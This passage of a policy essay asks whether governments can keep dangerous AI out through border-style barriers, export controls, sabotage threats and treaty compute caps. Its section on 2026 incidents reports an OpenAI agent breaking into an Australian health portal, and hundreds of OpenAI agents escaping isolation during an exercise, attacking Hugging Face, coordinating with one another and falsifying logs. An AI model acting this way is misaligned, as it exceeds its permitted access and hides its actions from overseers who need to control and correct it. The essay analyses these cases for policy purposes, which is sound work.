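A virus can spread like this, and so might a program that copies itself from one computer to another. But copying a program takes less than three days. If the copies doubled every hour, a barrier that stopped 99 per cent of them would delay their spread by less than seven hours.

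### Travel restrictions in 2020

Governments tried such barriers in the first months of Covid-19. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues simulated the epidemic in *The effect of travel restrictions* (2020), using a model that divides the world into more than 3,200 areas and moves people between them by air and land. They fitted the model to the cases travellers had carried out of China and estimated that the epidemic doubled in size every 4.2 days.

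They then compared a 40 per cent cut in travel to and from mainland China with a 90 per cent cut. If infected people had kept infecting others at the same rate, the rest of the world would have been detecting 170 imported cases a day by 1 March with the smaller cut and 35 with the larger. The difference is a little over two doublings, so the larger cut delayed imported cases by about ten more days, close to the eleven that the formula gives. Within mainland China, even the 90 per cent cut delayed the epidemic by two weeks at most.

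The ban on travel from Wuhan, which began on 23 January 2020, gained less time. Chinazzi and colleagues estimate that it delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by about three days, because the virus had already left Wuhan. In their model, the rest of the mainland had about 7,500 infections on the day before the ban. Tian and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of transmission control measures*, likewise found that the ban came too late to stop the virus from reaching 262 cities within 28 days.

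Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of population movement on the spread of 2019-nCoV in China*, calculated that without the ban there would have been 118 per cent more cases in the following week. That seems to contradict the point above, but 2.18 times as many cases is only just over one doubling, or about five days' growth.

The Wuhan ban did more for other countries, at least at first. In the simulation it cut the number of cases travellers carried abroad by 77 per cent, but the number rose again in the following weeks as other Chinese cities replaced Wuhan as the source. Wuhan accounted for about 86 per cent of exported cases before the ban, while Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen together accounted for more than half afterwards. A government that blocks one foreign source of AI could also find that the benefit is temporary if there are several others.

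An older model, of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Hong Kong, gives similar results. *Lessons from past pandemics*, a systematic review, reports that in this model a 99 per cent cut in air travel from infected regions would have delayed the peak by up to two weeks. Restricting land travel from the rest of China as well would have delayed it by about three and a half weeks. The 20 days in the calculation above fall between these two delays. The restrictions would have reduced the size of the epidemic by no more than 10 per cent.

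New Zealand did far better than this would suggest. It closed its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents on 19 March 2020, and most of its people did not encounter the virus until early 2022. By then more than 90 per cent of those eligible had received two vaccine doses. If the virus had doubled every 4.2 days throughout, a barrier would have had to stop all but about one crossing in 10⁵⁰ to delay it that long, which is absurd.

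The formula fails here because it assumes that whatever gets in keeps doubling. New Zealand's first lockdown ended the spread of the virus inside the country by June 2020. After that, arriving travellers spent two weeks in supervised isolation, and when a case slipped through, officials traced the contacts and, if necessary, locked down again. For well over a year they ended each outbreak, so the next one had to start from almost nothing. In the simulations by Chinazzi and colleagues, cutting travel also had a much larger effect when combined with lower transmission. When travel was cut and people in China infected each other half as often, new infections there never exceeded one per thousand people per day.

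A government that wanted to do the same with AI would have to find stray copies inside the country and shut them down before anyone duplicated them. It would lack most of New Zealand's advantages. Nearly everyone who entered New Zealand came through a few airports, the authorities could test them, and most of those infected were no longer a danger after two weeks. A model file can arrive over any internet connection, encryption can make it indistinguishable from other traffic, and it does not become less dangerous over time.

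### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is one of the few cases in which the effects of a government blocking a remote AI service have been measured. The country's data protection authority announced the ban on 31 March 2023 because of privacy concerns, and lifted it four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to them. The ban was meant to protect personal data rather than to keep out a dangerous system, but people could get round it in the same ways as they could a ban on a dangerous system.

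Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied how the ban affected programmers. They used the public records of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to follow more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. For each user they compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy, to remove the effects of anything that influenced all four countries, such as the approach of Easter.

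Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of the Italians' output, though they closed fewer "issues", which are reported bugs and other outstanding tasks. Less experienced users, meaning those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they struggled to correct, but they can't rule out that it had simply distracted them.

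These results replace more dramatic ones in the paper's first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which covered about 8,000 users. In that version, the chance that an Italian programmer would release a finished piece of software fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The fall occurred only among users who had listed an employer or other organisation, and only about 2.4 per cent of them released anything on a given day. Neither version gives much evidence of how a ban would affect programmers today, when AI systems are far better at writing code and programmers depend on them more. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy throughout the ban.

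The evidence on evasion has held up better. Many Italians looked for virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's traffic through another country so that the user appears to be there. In the first version of the study, the share of Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day of the ban. The use of bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9 per cent over the week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study, also found that VPN searches rose during the ban, and that they returned to their earlier level once it ended. Searches are only an indirect sign of evasion, because neither team could observe how many people used a VPN to reach ChatGPT.

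As Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, many companies don't allow VPNs on their networks, so people probably got round the ban mainly on private devices. As a security measure, such a ban restricts the wrong people, because law-abiding organisations lose access while anyone willing to spend ten minutes setting up a VPN keeps it.

The ban did give the Italian authority some influence over OpenAI, which wanted to return to the Italian market. A developer with no interest in that market would have had no reason to respond.

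China has a much more elaborate system for controlling internet traffic, and ChatGPT is not officially available there. But if Leahy and Alfour are right that Chinese developers trained their own systems on answers from American ones, those controls did not keep American AI away from the people best able to copy it. The Chinese government may not have wanted to stop those developers.

### The break-ins of 2026

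In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website from abroad. The site was a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme, and the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending, and it had already failed to get non-public data from a health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government later tabled in parliament.

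| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
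| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It found the incident only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs, and then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. It wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, where the email went unread for a day and a half. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

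No rule about Australian laboratories could have prevented this, because no Australian laboratory was involved. Australia's network defences did not keep the agent out or detect that it had been there. The Australian government learned of the intrusion because an American company investigated and chose to report it.

The damage seems to have been slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Albanese said there was no sign of a wider intrusion into the network. The incident was also not a full release, since there is no indication that the agent's weights left OpenAI. A more capable agent with a more harmful task, or one whose developer kept quiet, could have done much more damage in 92 days.

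Australia has responded with another unilateral measure. In November, Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review, including a duty on AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions. He also plans legislation in 2027 and a regulator with the power to impose large penalties, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters story in The Standard. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that for now they decide for themselves whether to do so. The law could shorten the next delay if the developer does business in Australia. It would have much less effect on a developer that doesn't, which is one reason governments also want arrangements with each other,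 such as the incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September to establish.

From 11 to 13 July, three weeks after the Medicare break-in, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, says that nearly 700 agents broke in during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in a *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that it did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

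The attack on Hugging Face shows how far a government can trust foreign laboratories to contain their systems, although it is not direct evidence about borders because Hugging Face and OpenAI are both based in the United States. OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies in the world, lost control of hundreds of agents during an exercise that was supposed to be safe, and Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was the attacker. The agents also cooperated, so treating each one as an independent attempt may greatly underestimate the risk.

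### What national defences can do

A country that can't keep foreign systems out can still make their attacks less likely to succeed through hardening, which means removing the weaknesses that an attacker could use. If hardening reduces the success rate of each attempt from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds falls from 63 to 10 per cent in the calculation above. This gain doesn't depend on where the attacker is or on what any other state agrees to.

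The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) reported in April that a frontier model could make progress in attacking simple networks. It often got stuck and needed further human guidance when defenders had divided the network into separate segments, especially when they had separated office computers from those that run machinery. The centre concluded that existing defences, properly installed, still provide "effective friction".

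It is uncertain how long this will remain true. By June, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months. (The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.) AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack that exploits it, so an organisation that takes weeks to install a repair may be too late. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* therefore advises boards to accept occasional brief outages caused by rapid or faulty repairs.

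Defenders can use AI too. The centre cites a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found 271 of the flaws that Mozilla repaired in a single release. The flaws were of familiar types, but the model found them far faster than earlier tools had. Blocking foreign AI services at the border might therefore be self-defeating, because it could deprive a country's own defenders of such tools while foreign attackers continued to use them.

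How serious that drawback is depends on how much defenders need the best systems. The Australian government has advised its agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should attend to long-neglected security basics instead, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. That may be right for an agency, which mostly installs fixes that others have written. It is less convincing for a software company like Mozilla, which has to find the flaws first. A country could probably avoid most of the problem by exempting security researchers from the block.

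Since some attacks will succeed anyway, limiting what an intruder can reach also matters. An organisation can keep sensitive records apart from public services, store backups where an intruder can't alter them, and practise running essential services by hand. Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* lists similar advice from the five countries' agencies, including isolating systems that don't need outside connections and testing recovery plans. These precautions also protect against human hackers and ordinary breakdowns, so they are worth having even if the fear of foreign AI proves exaggerated.

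Some dangers need defences outside computer networks. Someone who used a foreign AI system to design a virus would still need materials and equipment to make it. A government can require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check what customers order, and it can inspect parcels more easily than encrypted traffic. Even this control has gaps. Wilson noted as early as 2013 that people could buy DNA-making machines on eBay.

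This evidence is of limited use to a government worried mainly about ASI. Dividing a network into segments slowed down a model that still needed human help to get past the divisions. Nobody knows whether it would slow down a system substantially more capable than the network's designers, and waiting for such a system to arrive is not a safe way to find out.

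## Trying to stop other states with export controls and threats

A state that can't keep dangerous foreign AI systems out may try to stop other countries from building them. It can withhold what a rival needs, such as chips, chipmaking machines or access to advanced models (denial), or it can threaten to sabotage the rival's work. Denial can be studied in practice, because the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022. No state is publicly known to have sabotaged another's frontier AI project, so the argument about such threats relies on theory and the history of nuclear weapons.

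### How much time denial buys

Chips are easier to withhold than knowledge because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China also produces AI chips, but the Netherlands has never let it buy ASML's best machines, which limits the number and quality of the chips it can make.

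Gan calculates how much such shortages lengthen a follower's catch-up time. Let L be the leader's head start and T the catch-up time, both in months. If the leader's government cuts the follower's own research by a small fraction x, it adds about x × L months to T, and cutting diffusion by the same fraction adds about x × (T − L) months. The two effects sum to x × T, so slowing everything the follower does by a tenth makes the catch-up about a tenth longer.

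With a six-month head start and a twelve-month catch-up time, a 10 per cent cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months. With an eight-month head start and the same catch-up time, cutting research adds 0.8 months and cutting diffusion adds 0.4. With a four-month head start, cutting research adds 0.4 months and cutting diffusion adds 0.8. A government choosing between chip controls and secrecy therefore needs to know how far ahead its companies are.

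Chip controls reduce compute, but in Gan's model research speed rises only with the square root of compute. Controls would have to remove about 44 per cent of the follower's compute to slow its research by a quarter, which would gain a month and a half. Halving the growth rate of the follower's research capacity, so that its compute doubles every year instead of every six months, extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. These figures count only the time gained after the leader stops. Controls in force for years beforehand may also have widened the head start, which is a fixed input to the calculation.

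### Where American chip controls leak

American officials first limited the performance of the chips that companies could sell to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose slower connections to other chips kept it within the rules, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The United States extended its restrictions to cover the H800 in October 2023.

In December 2025, President Trump relaxed the policy and said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January, which include limiting shipments to China and Macau to half the number sold to US customers and having an independent American laboratory test the chips. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. The government never approved sales of the more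 advanced Blackwell generation, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. The Chinese government restricts imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors, so its own policy is part of the reason these chips don't reach the country. If linked together and run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 600,000 H200s could train a system with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in about seven hours.

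*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about where chips go after they are sold.

Renting is simpler than smuggling and was, until recently, usually legal. A Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. In mid-November 2026 it reversed this position in order to stop companies from getting round the controls through "data centers in third countries", as BIS (2026) put it. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration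 moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the change came days after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over his ties to a former leader of Megaspeed. The Singapore company rents computing power to Chinese customers and is under suspicion of diverting chips to China. (Huang was back within two weeks.)

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit covers linked data centres as well as single ones, and that it can apply to chips already installed if their use changes. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

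The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than seven months to do the work that 600,000 H200s could do in seven hours. A Chinese company that obeys the limit can still rent enough computing power for experiments, but not for training a frontier system.

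Compliance with the rule is harder to predict, because exporters and data centres have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, and customers can hide behind intermediaries. The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. That bill has passed only the House of Representatives.

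The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would have come from renting data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the United States closed both routes completely and China replaced none of the loss, China would have about 60 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had. With Gan's square root, its research would run at about 77 per cent of its former speed, which in his scenario would extend the catch-up time by a little less than a month and a half.

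Congress may soon close more gaps. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their advanced processors are, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling and servicing chipmaking equipment for China. The Match Act matters most in the long run, because rules about Nvidia's chips become ineffective once China can make enough good chips itself. ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, still expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from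 China.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In October 2025 it had estimated that models with downloadable weights, including American ones such as Meta's Llama, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the controls, since nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. But a lag of only months after more than three years of chip controls shows that they have not kept China far from the frontier and are insufficient to stop Chinese development. They probably do have some effect, because Chinese companies would be unlikely to smuggle and rent chips at this cost and risk if they had enough.

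### Denying models and knowledge

A rival with few chips can save some research work by distilling a better model. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Developers can search for and close such accounts. A broader measure is to cut off all foreign users, as in the June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic models.

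Broadly cutting off access to AI models removes the easiest way to collect their answers, but anyone with a VPN and a false identity may still get in, and answers collected earlier remain useful. A cut-off is therefore unlikely to be enough to stop a determined copier. It can also shut out defenders in friendly countries, which could harm the country imposing it if it weakens allies whose networks connect to its own.

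Controls on ideas have a longer history. In 1954, the United States put cryptography on its list of munitions, which made it a crime to export encryption technology without a licence. This worked while governments did most of the research. Then, in a 1976 paper, two academics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, described public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Others soon published a practical method, and the technology became valuable to banks and later to online shops.

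By the early 1990s, American companies were selling weakened versions of their software abroad. The export edition of Netscape's web browser, for example, used keys of only 40 bits, so an eavesdropper had about a trillion possible keys to try. In 1995, a French researcher found one in eight days with about 120 workstations. Anyone could get stronger encryption elsewhere. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free program called PGP, and because the law restricted exporting its code electronically, supporters printed it in books, shipped them abroad and scanned the pages. A 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods.

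The courts also hindered export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued after the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence to publish an encryption program. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the Constitution. An appeals court reached a similar conclusion in another case in 2000. By then the government had dropped most of its restrictions on ordinary encryption software.

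The controls probably kept strong encryption out of many foreign products for some years, but they also left a weakness that outlasted them. In 2015, researchers found that an attacker could trick many modern browsers and websites, including the National Security Agency's website, into using the old export-grade keys. Whether the policy was self-defeating depends on how much useful foreign traffic American intelligence read in the meantime, which only the government knows.

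AI algorithms resemble cryptography in that a method can be described in a paper, people abroad can rediscover it, and American courts might strike down a law against publishing it. Unpublished weights are easier to protect, and a frontier system also needs large amounts of hardware, which encryption never did. The history of encryption controls is therefore strong evidence against controls on published ideas, but much weaker evidence against controls on chips.

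### What denial does to the rivalry

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made one of the best-known arguments for denial. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips to build. If China could get them, it might match the United States. If it could not, the United States and its allies might take a lead and perhaps make it permanent. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he argued that withholding chips would also give democracies a buffer, which they could spend on building powerful AI more carefully. (Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, would gain commercially too.)

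Amodei's two aims compete, because a government that uses its lead to proceed more cautiously gives up some of that lead. The safety argument works only if someone slows down, but Tang describes the American aim as keeping an edge over China, and that aim doesn't commit anyone to using the edge for safety.

Critics reply that denial makes the other side more hostile. This effect can be roughly assessed with the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If export controls widen the lead to 0.3 and change nothing else, the chance drops to 40 per cent. But if they also raise enmity to 0.8, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. In this model, denial makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it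 increases the enmity.

A spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. In December 2024, China retaliated against wider American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce.

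China's response to the November rule was milder. Its commerce ministry said that the rule violated understandings between Trump and Xi Jinping and warned of countermeasures. But the two leaders met in Shenzhen that same week, and on 24 November China extended the suspension of the minerals ban by two months. Beijing may only be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Still, the episode is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that each new control makes cooperation impossible.

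A second objection is that denying China chips pushes it to build a supply chain that outsiders can't monitor. Today's best chips come from a handful of companies whose sales records an inspector could check. If Chinese factories made comparable chips in large numbers, other states might not know how many existed, and a later treaty limiting compute would be harder to verify. Other states might then learn more about China's computing power by selling it older chips that report their location than by selling it none.

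China was already seeking independence before the controls, which weakens this objection. It set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before them, and it now restricts imports of the H200 although the United States has allowed the sales. Selling China more American chips would therefore delay its own production by less than the objection assumes. Buyers could also use tracked chips alongside domestic ones that nobody tracks. The controls have probably made China's programme somewhat more urgent, but China would have pursued it anyway. They could become self-defeating if the extra unmonitored production eventually outweighs the compute they withheld, though there is no good estimate of either quantity.

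### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that keeps control could dominate everyone else, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger. They expect threatened states to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and think that knowing this should deter each side from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the great powers. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.)

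A state trying to sabotage another's AI project could escalate in steps. Its spies could steal information about the project, or its hackers could quietly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear to one another in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

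Deterrence requires more than the ability to do damage. Suppose a state would gain W from reaching superintelligence first and lose C if a rival wrecked the attempt. If sabotage stops it with probability q, the attempt is unattractive only when

q > W / (W + C).

If the prize is worth nine times the potential loss, q has to exceed 90 per cent. Yet q is itself a product, because the rival has to notice the project in time, be willing to attack and then succeed. If each has an 80 per cent chance given the one before, q is only 51 per cent, which is enough to deter a state only if it would lose about as much from a wrecked project as it would gain from success. (All of these figures are invented.)

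Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states would notice a rival's dangerous project in time. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what is running in it, and a breakthrough in algorithms might need no unusual building. A government could miss such a project or attack a harmless one. In a reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets from intelligence agencies, which can recruit employees and read internal messages. That is plausible for today's American companies, but it would become less so if governments took security seriously, and threats of sabotage from rivals would give them good reason to.

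A state making such a threat also needs a threshold for acting on it. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves and rapidly improve. But companies are automating their research gradually, and no single event marks the start of that rapid improvement. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that the threshold has to be clearer and come earlier, while a rival still has time to react. But an earlier threshold would cover more ordinary commercial research, and governments would find it harder to believe that anyone would risk a war over that.

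Escalation is the most serious problem. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the research organisation RAND, question the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike first, on uncertain intelligence, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The target may be a nuclear power that regards a bombed data centre as an act of war. Covert cyberattacks are less provocative but easier to blame on the wrong party. During a crisis, a government might mistake an accident, like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for the work of a foreign enemy and retaliate.

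Attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage usually delays a programme and sometimes makes the target more determined. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 turned a hesitant effort into a determined, secret weapons programme. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who lost track of its enriched uranium. AI projects may recover faster, since bombing chips and buildings leaves copies of the weights and algorithms elsewhere intact.

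A state that threatened sabotage on its own would therefore be unlikely to stop a project it couldn't see or one that could recover from an attack. The threat would backfire if it drove the work into hidden, dispersed sites or started a war over a false alarm. It could still make a government hesitate before openly trying to build superintelligence, because even a modest chance of attack matters when the project costs hundreds of billions of dollars. To make the threat more reliable, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose greater transparency between rivals, including AI-assisted inspections. Rivals that agreed on such inspections, and on the threshold that would justify an attack, would no longer be acting unilaterally.

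## What research and computing a treaty would forbid

Two detailed draft treaties ban building superintelligence. Neither relies on that ban alone, because nobody can be sure that a system is superintelligent until it exists, and by then the ban has failed. Both drafts therefore also limit the computing used for training, which a developer can estimate in advance. The newer draft limits research as well.

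Miotti wrote the older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), while working at the AI company Conjecture. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the newer one.

Miotti would ban human-level AI, which he defines as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. A lawyer could argue that today's chatbots already meet this definition. Scher and his co-authors define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector can safely test. They therefore propose a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser only has to prove that the training run was too large.

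They would rather limit what a system can do than how much computing is used to train it. But developers can't reliably predict a new system's abilities before training it.

### Limits on training and chips

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Training allowed under supervision | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of existing systems | No separate limit | Forbidden above 10²³ FLOP |
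| Existing systems above the main limit | Illegal to possess or use | Legal to use |
| Chips outside monitored sites | No numerical limit | No cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Research on better methods | Unrestricted | Controlled or banned |

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. A developer can therefore train a system with 40 billion weights on about 4 trillion tokens using 10²⁴ FLOP, or one with 1.7 billion weights on a trillion tokens using 10²² FLOP.

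Several well-known models already exceeded the main limit in 2025. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows where the danger begins and better methods will make a system trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable each year. They compare the limit with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of existing warships.

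The two drafts treat existing systems differently. Under Miotti's, civilians and armed forces could not possess or use a system above the limit, so companies would have to withdraw their best products. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such systems in mid-2025, many with weights anyone could download, and concluded that nobody could stop people from using them. Their draft instead limits further training to 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek used further training to turn V3 into R1, which reasons step by step before it answers. R1's total was about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and on these rounded figures the conversion took several times the draft's limit.

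The drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because chips handle those faster. Read literally, his definition would exclude most of their training operations. Scher and colleagues count the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't get under the limit by using fewer bits per number.

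Between the lower and upper limits, Miotti would make developers show that they have taken precautions, such as securing the weights, assessing risks and hiring outside auditors. Scher and colleagues would make them submit their code, data and an estimate of the computing they would use before they start. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to agree in writing.

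The limit on chips is meant to make the limit on training hard to evade. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, they reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster this small can therefore do the training that needs no permission, but the forbidden kind would take years. An owner can't avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster on paper, because the definition of a cluster counts chips together if they share a building, have a fast connection to one another or work on the same task.

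A developer might still try to combine many small clusters in different places. If the slow connections between them did not slow training, ten clusters of 16 chips each would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days. In practice they slow it a lot, but companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce the loss, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Peter Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces.

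Governments could also lower the limit on chips, but small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate 10,000 chips in one place, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. The limit of 16 chips would therefore already be hard to enforce. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that this limit is twice the number MIRI's researchers called clearly safe in the book.

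### How a fixed limit erodes

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor r every year, a limit has to drop from L₀ to L₁ to hold capability constant after

t = ln(L₀ / L₁) / ln(r) years.

Scher and colleagues assume that r is 3, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The table shows how long the limit would take to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, with steady progress alone and with one extra 7.2-fold jump.

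| Yearly fall in compute needed | Steady progress | With one extra jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

By then, the owner of 16 H100s could match the most capable system that the treaty originally allowed, in about a week and without telling anyone.

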